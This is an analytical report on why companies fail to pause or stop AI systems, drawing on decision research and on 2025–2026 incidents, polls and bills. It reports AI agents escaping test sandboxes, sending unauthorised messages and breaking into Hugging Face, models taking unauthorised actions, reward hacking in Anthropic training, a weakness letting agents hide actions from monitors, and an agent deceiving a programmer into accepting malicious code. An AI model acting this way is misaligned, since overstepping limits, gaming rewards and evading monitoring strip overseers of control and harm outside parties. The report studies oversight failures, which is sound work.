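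In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, published in 1976, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested whether people put more money into a failing choice when they had made it themselves. He asked 240 business students to play an executive allocating research money to two divisions of a company. Some chose which division would receive the first $10 million, while others read that a previous executive had chosen. They all then learned that the chosen division had done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. No other group gave the chosen division as much as $10 million on average.

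Students who had inherited the failing division gave it much less money than those who had chosen it themselves, although any need for more money was just as great. Staw concluded that people were trying to justify their own earlier choice. If executives do the same, whoever approved an AI system's launch is poorly placed to decide whether it should keep running. But the students were spending imaginary money, and none of the company accounts discussed below shows that this motive kept an AI system running.

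A project can also continue because people get used to its faults. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights. Engineers investigated, judged the risk acceptable and let the shuttle fly again, so damage that nobody had expected at first came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She argued that managers had mostly followed the organisation's own rules, and rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule.

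Vaughan also described *structural secrecy*, in which the division of work in a large organisation keeps people from seeing a whole problem even when nobody is hiding anything. A related problem is diffuse responsibility, in which several people could stop a system but each thinks the decision is someone else's.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A company can fail to stop a system even when nobody wants it to continue. When the American stock market opened on 1 August 2012, one of eight servers at the trading firm Knight Capital was still running old code, which began sending orders by mistake. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

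According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight Capital, the firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them when they arrived. Once the trading went wrong, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse.

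Knight had no adequate procedure for such an emergency, so its staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. Disconnecting it from the market first would have given them time to find the cause. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a trading firm loses business when it disconnects, but Knight was losing $10 million a minute while its staff searched for the right repair.

### Tay and the flattering GPT-4o

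Microsoft had an easier decision with Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Anyone could see the posts, and stopping Tay caused little disruption because few people depended on it. Microsoft later limited Sydney instead of withdrawing it.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it so flattering and agreeable that it encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched the update based on the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

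OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April. Late on 27 April, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day, it began returning users to the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The testers' impression was hard to compare with the trial results because it wasn't a number. The results were also less reassuring than they looked, because they partly measured whether people liked the model's answers. People often like flattery, so the fault could have improved the score. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let testers' concerns block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

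About seven weeks before the update, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised a new OpenAI post on safety. Fortune (2025) reported his view that the post biased the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The GPT-4o testers had no such evidence. An operator that requires it will tend to overrule people who notice a problem early, when they can describe it but can't yet measure it.

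### A model that OpenAI paused and brought back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused a model before any public release. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods. In a trial with a limited number of staff, the model did things that its users had not authorised and that OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted.

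OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it, before restoring limited access. This sequence is sensible because limited use can reveal faults that tests miss while the company can still stop the model easily.

OpenAI had less evidence to support restarting. It replayed a small set of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged all the missed actions to be low severity. One was a command that could have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before running.

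OpenAI may have been right about the severity, since the possible damage was confined to one machine. But no harm occurred partly because the command happened to fail, and Vaughan's account of the shuttle shows how an organisation can come to treat near misses as reassuring. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, and said it was adjusting them to interrupt legitimate work less often.

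### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, as the company summarised in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in tests of hacking ability escaped their restricted environment, communicated without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A technical report from OpenAI gives the dates on which people noticed problems and what they decided:

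- *Around 26 May*: an internal team saw unauthorised messages and forbidden internet access.
- *27 June*: after a security alert, responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required.
- *5 July*: responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and began repairs.
- *7 July*: the hacking tests resumed.
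- *11–13 July*: agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- *19–20 July*: another alert led OpenAI to its agents' part in the break-in. It stopped the tests and began containing the damage.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*, and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

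The OpenAI case is closer to structural secrecy than to normalisation of deviance, because different people seem to have seen different parts of the problem. OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know how significant the agents' messages were. The case resembles normalisation of deviance in that people saw problems in May, June and July and work continued each time, but in Vaughan's account the same community of engineers kept returning to the damaged seals.

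It explains the 27 June decision less well, because those responders had linked the activity to a particular test. They may have thought that suspicious behaviour was normal in a hacking test and that the restricted environment would contain it. If so, the test's purpose made it easier for them to dismiss a real warning.

The restart on 7 July shows that repairing only the latest fault may not be enough. OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used, but by 8 July agents had reached the internet another way. A longer pause would have delayed a test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release, which seems minor compared with a break-in at another company. Although the responders didn't know that a break-in would follow, they knew that agents had already taken control of an internal service.

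Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Outsiders have examined the agents' conduct more closely than these decisions. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, published a separate investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7–13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

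### Who had the authority to pause

OpenAI's plan after the incident includes clarifying who may pause or end an activity and who must approve restarting it. The company is also building tools to stop all tests of a given type at once. Both would have been useful on 27 June, when on-call staff had to decide whether to stop.

A new rule at OpenAI puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue an activity after a serious alert. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

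Pausing a system after an alert can make sense even when the alert is probably false, if a pause costs much less than a missed break-in. Suppose a needless pause wastes $50,000 of computing and a missed break-in costs $10 million. The intervention threshold is then about a 0.5% chance that the break-in is real. Staff who are 99% sure that an alert is false should still pause the system, because the remaining 1% is above that threshold.

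The rule would have been too slow to prevent Knight Capital's losses. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something, so sending the alert and then applying the rule could take an hour, and Knight's losses were complete by then. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, lasted days. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

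Companies can also lose track of who is responsible when they describe an agent as acting alone. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies call a system autonomous when it does something spectacular, but call it a misused tool when the harm is ordinary. She calls this "responsibility laundering". Responsibility can also spread across developers, operators, users and the system itself until nobody seems responsible enough, according to the same article.

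OpenAI accepted that its safeguards had failed. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI's security practices were "insufficient", and argued that no single company can test for everything that might go wrong. Her criticism applies even if the agents' behaviour was surprising, because people at OpenAI chose the restrictions and decided when to resume the tests.

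### OpenAI's pauses from July to October

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited service fairly quickly and then reviewed each kind of work separately. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack.

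OpenAI then had to decide what to do about Astra, a forthcoming model that had not taken part. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it said that tests over the previous few days meant it could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which links dangerous abilities to safeguards, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

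On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This kind of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The largest planned training run remained on hold. The company told Fortune (2026) that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. Fortune also noted that the framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. The pause can therefore be read both as a response to trouble and as the company keeping its promise.

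OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company confirmed the Critical rating but judged its safeguards good enough for release. It had tested whether models given difficult hacking tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

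That is a large difference on a relevant test, but it doesn't show how Astra or a later version would behave elsewhere. By the end of the month, OpenAI had decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to OpenAI researchers' concerns and the need to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour.

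OpenAI heeded staff concerns this time and held the model back, which it had not done with GPT-4o. Any of three differences could explain why. The researchers may have had stronger evidence, since Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The fault was also more threatening than GPT-4o's flattery, and it came to light soon after the Hugging Face incident.

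OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India dated the episode to 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

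On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

### Anthropic's rollback, freeze and halted tests

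Anthropic took some precautions before its models caused trouble outside the company. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun to show signs of *reward hacking*, or finding ways to earn rewards in training without doing the assigned task. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the behaviour appeared, and it changed the training tasks.

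In April it froze changes for about a month to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat, and reinstated each only after fixing it. In some other cases, human reviewers had dismissed valid automated warnings as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

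Anthropic doesn't say why those reviewers dismissed the warnings, but it says it was creating training environments faster than its systems could check them, and that people had to judge each one the monitors flagged. After enough flags, reviewers may start to expect the next one to be false, as people do in research on false alarms. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss, which will help only if reviewers also have time to examine them properly.

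On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during hacking tests. It had reviewed its records after learning of OpenAI's incident. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April, so Anthropic may have taken about three months to discover the access. Anthropic said the two organisations it reached had not noticed the activity.

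Anthropic paused outside groups' hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed under new monitoring, while some high-risk environments remained paused for manual review. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release checks, and it has since added tests for such misbehaviour.

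### What was noticed, and how quickly

The table shows the first known sign of trouble in each case, the time until the company acted, and what it chose to do.

| System or activity | First known sign, and who noticed | Time until action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Abusive posts, seen by the public | Less than a day | Withdraw |
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Odd behaviour, felt by expert testers before launch | Three days after launch | Roll back |
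| OpenAI's long-running model (2026) | Unauthorised actions in a staff trial | No dates given | Pause, then restore with monitoring |
| OpenAI's hacking tests (2026) | Messages and internet access, seen by an internal team | About eight weeks | Continue, restart after repairs, then stop |
| Astra (2026) | High hacking ability, found by OpenAI's tests | A few days | Delay, then clear for release with monitoring |
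| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Unauthorised behaviour, found by OpenAI's researchers | Before release | Shelve |
| Mythos Preview training (2026) | Reward hacking, seen by Anthropic | After about three days of training | Roll back |
| Anthropic's hacking tests (2026) | Break-ins, found in Anthropic's review of old records | Up to about three months | Pause, then resume |

The companies acted fastest when they could easily see the behaviour and undo the change. Everyone could read Tay's posts, and OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier versions to return to. The companies responded most slowly to hacking tests, where nobody put the signs together or looked at the records in time. But the table includes only cases that became public. A company that saw a warning, carried on and suffered no harm had little reason to announce it, so the table probably leaves out many decisions to continue.

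Little is publicly known about how people felt when making these decisions. OpenAI's technical report records what responders found and advised, but not whether they were frightened, tired or reluctant to halt colleagues' work. The GPT-4o testers' feeling was a judgement about the model and doesn't show whether the model upset them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures from OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, but a departure alone doesn't show what someone felt about a pause. The experiments on fear, pity and fatigue describe reactions these employees might have had, but can't explain what happened inside either company.

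### What competition does to a pause

A company that pauses may fall behind rivals that continue. Anthropic had promised not to continue development without adequate safeguards, but changed its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the same month, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training. The two decisions are compatible, because a short rollback delays a company far less than stopping while others catch up.

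One argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But if every company reasons this way, the promise to pause will be weakest when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to take risks.

Anthropic has since delayed its work without an incident forcing it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may have gone beyond what Anthropic promised in its February policy, but because it was voluntary, the company could choose differently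 next time.

Anthropic had also held back the general release of some new models, according to Scripps News (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei wrote of "costly delays", and customers may object as well. When Anthropic suspended its newest models in June, the head of one security company told Bloomberg Government that access to Mythos didn't necessarily need restricting yet (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*).

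Keeping a system running with more monitoring requires extra computing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. This expense gives a company a reason to cut back on monitoring once the memory of an incident fades, though it is easier to bear than stopping the system completely.

Investors didn't appear to punish Anthropic for the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. But funds that follow certain stock indexes had to buy the shares that day, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the pause. It also reports that Anthropic had disclosed in its October share prospectus a delay of more than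 a month, so some investors already knew.

The prospectus makes the claim of a delay more believable, since a false statement there could have legal consequences. It doesn't let outsiders check the original schedule or judge whether the extra time was enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, responded to that company's August pause by arguing that what matters is giving safety work enough time to meet a reasonable standard, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Anthropic says it will extend its own delay if it is not satisfied with progress by January, but the company itself will make that judgment.

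## Does public alarm lead to stricter control of AI?

Public alarm about AI has coincided with broad support for controlling it but, so far, little binding law. By September 2026, most Americans wanted AI companies to be required to meet safety standards. Many had already wanted tighter control before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The best-known bill to follow that disclosure was still in committee in late November.

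### Did people become more alarmed after July?

A pollster would have to ask similar groups the same question before and after the incident to show that it alarmed people. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare.

In mid-March 2026, Quinnipiac University phoned 1,397 American adults, and 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That was 11 points more than in April 2025, as Birnbaum (2026) reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*. By 30 September the figure was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two-point drop is within the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error, so it is no real change, and the clear rise in pessimism came before July. But people answering this question may think mostly about jobs or schools, so fear of agents escaping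 control could have grown without affecting the result.

Polls on the pace of AI are harder to compare. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view between 17 and 23 February. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% told the Associated Press-NORC Center in September that AI was developing "too fast".

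In Pew's poll, 16% of respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the later poll chose one of the three speeds. The share who said "too quickly" is almost the same in both polls if the undecided are counted. If they are excluded, Pew's figure rises to 75%, and the later poll shows a fall of about ten points.

Answers to questions about human survival vary even more. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% chose one of the two highest levels of concern. MarketingProfs reported that 36% were very or somewhat concerned in late 2024, and YouGov found that concern rose again during 2025.

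Quinnipiac's September poll found 73% of respondents very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Alarm may well have grown since 2024, but Quinnipiac's question is easier to agree with than one about AI ending the human race, because something can threaten survival without ending it. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports on a different question, with 52% of voters polled between 28 February and 2 March 2026 extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

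Well before these polls, the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, had found Americans increasingly opposed to building AI systems with minds. It questioned them in 2021 and 2023 for its AI, Morality and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI.

None of these polls can show whether fear of losing control of AI rose after July 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a survey of 5,154 adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August, and OpenAI's disclosure came on 21 July. Comparing answers from before and after the disclosure could come closer to isolating its effect, provided that the early and late respondents were otherwise alike.

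### Support without fear, and fear without priority

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Only 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% supported the standards without expressing that concern. They may expect someone to check a powerful product before a company sells it.

In the same poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. A law that dealt only with autonomous agents would not address the more common concern.

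Even before OpenAI's disclosure, voters wanted a way to shut AI down. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported that voters of both parties thought companies should build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and control them. The institute works to turn public concern into regulation, so its choice of questions calls for some caution. But in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

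People can believe AI is dangerous without voting on that belief. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. Although 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Politicians who did nothing about AI therefore had little reason to expect these voters to punish them.

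In November, by contrast, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But Jain's voters were allowed to name only two issues. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity costs, water use and noise, so its figure could include voters who were worried about their electricity bills and not about extinction.

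People also disagree about how far control should go. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down to allow for that evaluation. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one.

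CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a poll taken on 16–18 September, also found that people preferred slowing AI to stopping it. It attributes this partly to hopes for medical discoveries and a belief that the United States must compete with China. Fear may therefore make people want safer AI without making them want less of it. This would fit the Corion experiments, in which seeing AI as slightly more threatening did not consistently increase support for bans.

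### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to restrict, slow or shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and that the government could not shut down a system directly.

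The secretary could act if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The response would have to be proportionate, so officials might first order a company to disable one of the system's abilities. A company that defied an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

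The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill applies to systems offered to outside users and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could still dispute whether an attack that reached another company's servers counted as part of a test.

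Some critics think Lieu and Moran reacted too quickly. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that companies might do only the minimum the government requires instead of competing on safety. That could happen with any minimum standard, though a minimum would still help if some companies would otherwise do less.

On 26 November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected chair of their caucus on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended on 3 January. Otherwise its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

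People who support a shutdown power may still oppose a slowdown. On 8 October, Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, both backed a kill switch but rejected slowing AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. A Quinnipiac poll had just found that 77% of Americans wanted companies to slow down or stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems.

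### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to discuss good practice, but they did not agree to any new binding rules. People had told Quinnipiac they wanted independent checking to be required, and the accord provides some of that checking without making it mandatory.

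Public alarm may have contributed to the accord, but the industry may have too. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, and the leaders of several rival companies agreed with him. Two days later Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He signed the accord about two weeks after that. This sequence doesn't show whether voters, the companies or a wish to avoid binding rules persuaded him.

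### What came after the alarm and what it caused

Some measures that seem to respond to the incident began before it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. It grew out of a draft that its sponsors had released on 4 June (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trump had also signed an order in June letting the government spend up to a month vetting advanced models for national security risks before their release.

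The Kill Switch Act is more clearly connected to the incident, which its sponsors cited. But Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that Lieu also gave Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason. Two days is very little time to write such a detailed bill, so he and Moran had probably started earlier and used the news to introduce it.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Connection with the July incident |
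|---|---|---|
| Federal vetting of advanced models | June | None, because it came first |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft on 4 June, bill on 23 July | May have affected the timing, but not the original draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | One of the sponsors' stated reasons |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, to set guidelines for tracking and controlling agents | Announced on 9 September | An example its sponsors cited |
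| Oregon order on safeguards for AI that the state buys | 23 September | Unclear |
| White House accord | 29 September | Unclear |

The midterm elections in November may have made binding rules more likely. Democrats won majorities in both houses, and Moran became one of three chairs of a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. Among other tasks, the caucus will assess the causes of AI malfunctions and inform Congress's response. But the election result alone is weak evidence of a mandate on AI, because about four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the subject, and voters had many other reasons to choose a party.

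### Should anyone call the agents "rogue"?

Many reports said that OpenAI's agents had gone "rogue". Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the harm done by algorithms, thinks such language excuses the company. "OpenAI did this," she said, in remarks reported by Zee News. She compared the language to an airline blaming cancelled flights on a computer that was smarter than its staff.

Rumman Chowdhury objects to how the word influences the choice of remedy. She argues that calls for a big off switch let the industry avoid a structural problem, because companies give agents tools and credentials the agents don't need. She also wants "effective shutdown capabilities" and independent testing, but argues that a switch doesn't replace limits on what an agent can access.

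She has a strong case, because a switch helps only after someone has noticed a problem and decided to use it, and at OpenAI people noticed warning signs for weeks before the company stopped the tests. Limits on access work even when nobody is watching, but they can also fail. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI had intended to isolate these agents, but they broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, so giving them fewer credentials might not have been enough.

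Other researchers see the incident as a fair warning about loss of control. Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it a "warning shot" against making AI smarter. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, expects more autonomous attacks if development continues on its current course. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told the Los Angeles Times that incidents could become far more severe within one to three years.

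The argument assumes only that agents exceed what their operator authorised and that more capable agents can do more damage that way, so it doesn't require a machine to rebel.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is more sceptical. He notes that investors take OpenAI's stories about dangerous models to mean that the models are powerful. Others pointed out that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, so the result should not have been very surprising. These are good reasons to check the company's account, but Hugging Face detected the attack independently, so OpenAI didn't invent it to impress investors.

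People can want better limits on AI agents without believing that the agents are rebelling. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism but takes the incidents seriously. It describes an agent in a British government test that invented human identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code.

People who drop the word also disagree about how strict the rules should be. Thierer, like O'Neil, rejects the idea of a machine acting of its own accord, and says the system was directed to do something and did it. He uses this to argue against a government-mandated switch, while O'Neil wants more independent oversight.

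### Does a humanlike AI take the blame for its maker?

O'Neil's concern has some experimental support, but much of the research is about users and co-workers, not companies. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, varied a robot's autonomy in a task people did with it. When the robot was more autonomous, people blamed it more and blamed themselves and other participants less.

Joo (2024) tested O'Neil's concern more directly in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, which asked people about moral violations involving AI. In some experiments, participants imagined the AI with human details such as a name and a hobby. People who saw a more humanlike mind in the AI blamed it more. When they had to divide blame among the parties, they also tended to give the company less. But when they rated each party separately, they blamed the company no less.

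A humanlike description may therefore protect a company in some kinds of decisions but not others. A jury dividing damages has to assign less to one party if it assigns more to another, but a voter can blame an AI system and still want strict rules for the company that made it. Public opinion in September fits the voter's case, since 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies after two months of headlines about rogue agents. Trust might have been even lower, though, if the headlines hadn't used the word "rogue".

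Describing an AI system as humanlike can also lead people to hold its developers more responsible. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein and colleagues described an AI involved in making a painting either as a tool or as something closer to an artist. When the description was more humanlike, people gave less responsibility to the artist who used the system and more to the technologist who developed it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both user and developer, so blame that moved from one to the other would have stayed with the same company.

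## What helps people act on evidence when a system alarms or moves them?

The remedy with the most support is a stop control that works whether or not the AI system cooperates. Other remedies are to make the decision before anyone is frightened by the system or feels sorry for it, or to give the decision to someone less involved. Most remedies come from aviation, heavy industry and medicine, and there seems to be no controlled test of whether they help people stop an AI system at the right moment.

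| Remedy | Borrowed from | Experience with AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stop criteria written in advance | Chemical plants, aviation, clinical trials | Companies have adopted some; one test of a warning monitor |
| A decision-maker with no stake in the system | Aviation regulation, clinical trials | A few real cases |
| A stop control outside the system | Industrial machinery | Tests show that models may ignore a message; outside controls have worked in real incidents |
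| Practice drills | Aviation | No known test of stop drills |
| Pauses that can be undone | Aviation | Several real cases |

### Writing the stop criteria in advance

An overseer who has written down what will make her stop a system only has to check whether it has happened. She might decide to stop an email agent if it deletes more than twenty messages in a minute, even if it gives a polite explanation. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous technology, describes a similar approach in chemical plants, where sensors trigger an automatic shutdown when a measurement crosses a limit. Researchers planning a clinical trial also often specify which results would end it early.

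Aviation shows that a written rule may not be enough, even when people have the means to follow it. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and climb away if their approach is unstable. According to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of such cases. The industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. An AI operator could go further and have software pause an agent when it meets a criterion, leaving the overseer to decide whether to restart it.

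The agent would then stay paused if the overseer froze or looked away. Similarly, an 1898 rule book for London's Metropolitan Railway required a driver who set off a warning charge on the track to stop and to treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. An operator could likewise pause an agent whenever its monitoring software stops reporting.

Criteria catch only the problems their writers foresaw, and an agent can drift into causing harm through a series of small steps, none of which would trigger a rule by itself. Software may be able to spot the pattern. In a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori that Perez cites, a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps in advance. The study used AI agents and did not test whether a person would act on the monitor's warnings.

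People can also explain a warning away. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, operators blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with condensation. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

### Giving the decision to someone with no stake in the system

In Staw's experiment, people put less money into a failing project if someone else had chosen it. Someone who neither built an AI system nor gains from it may therefore find it easier to stop the system. Many clinical trials have an independent committee that reviews the results as they come in and can recommend ending the trial.

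Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft against its maker's wishes. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before investigators had established the cause. But an outside authority doesn't guarantee a fast decision. The US agency was the last major regulator to act, two days after China.

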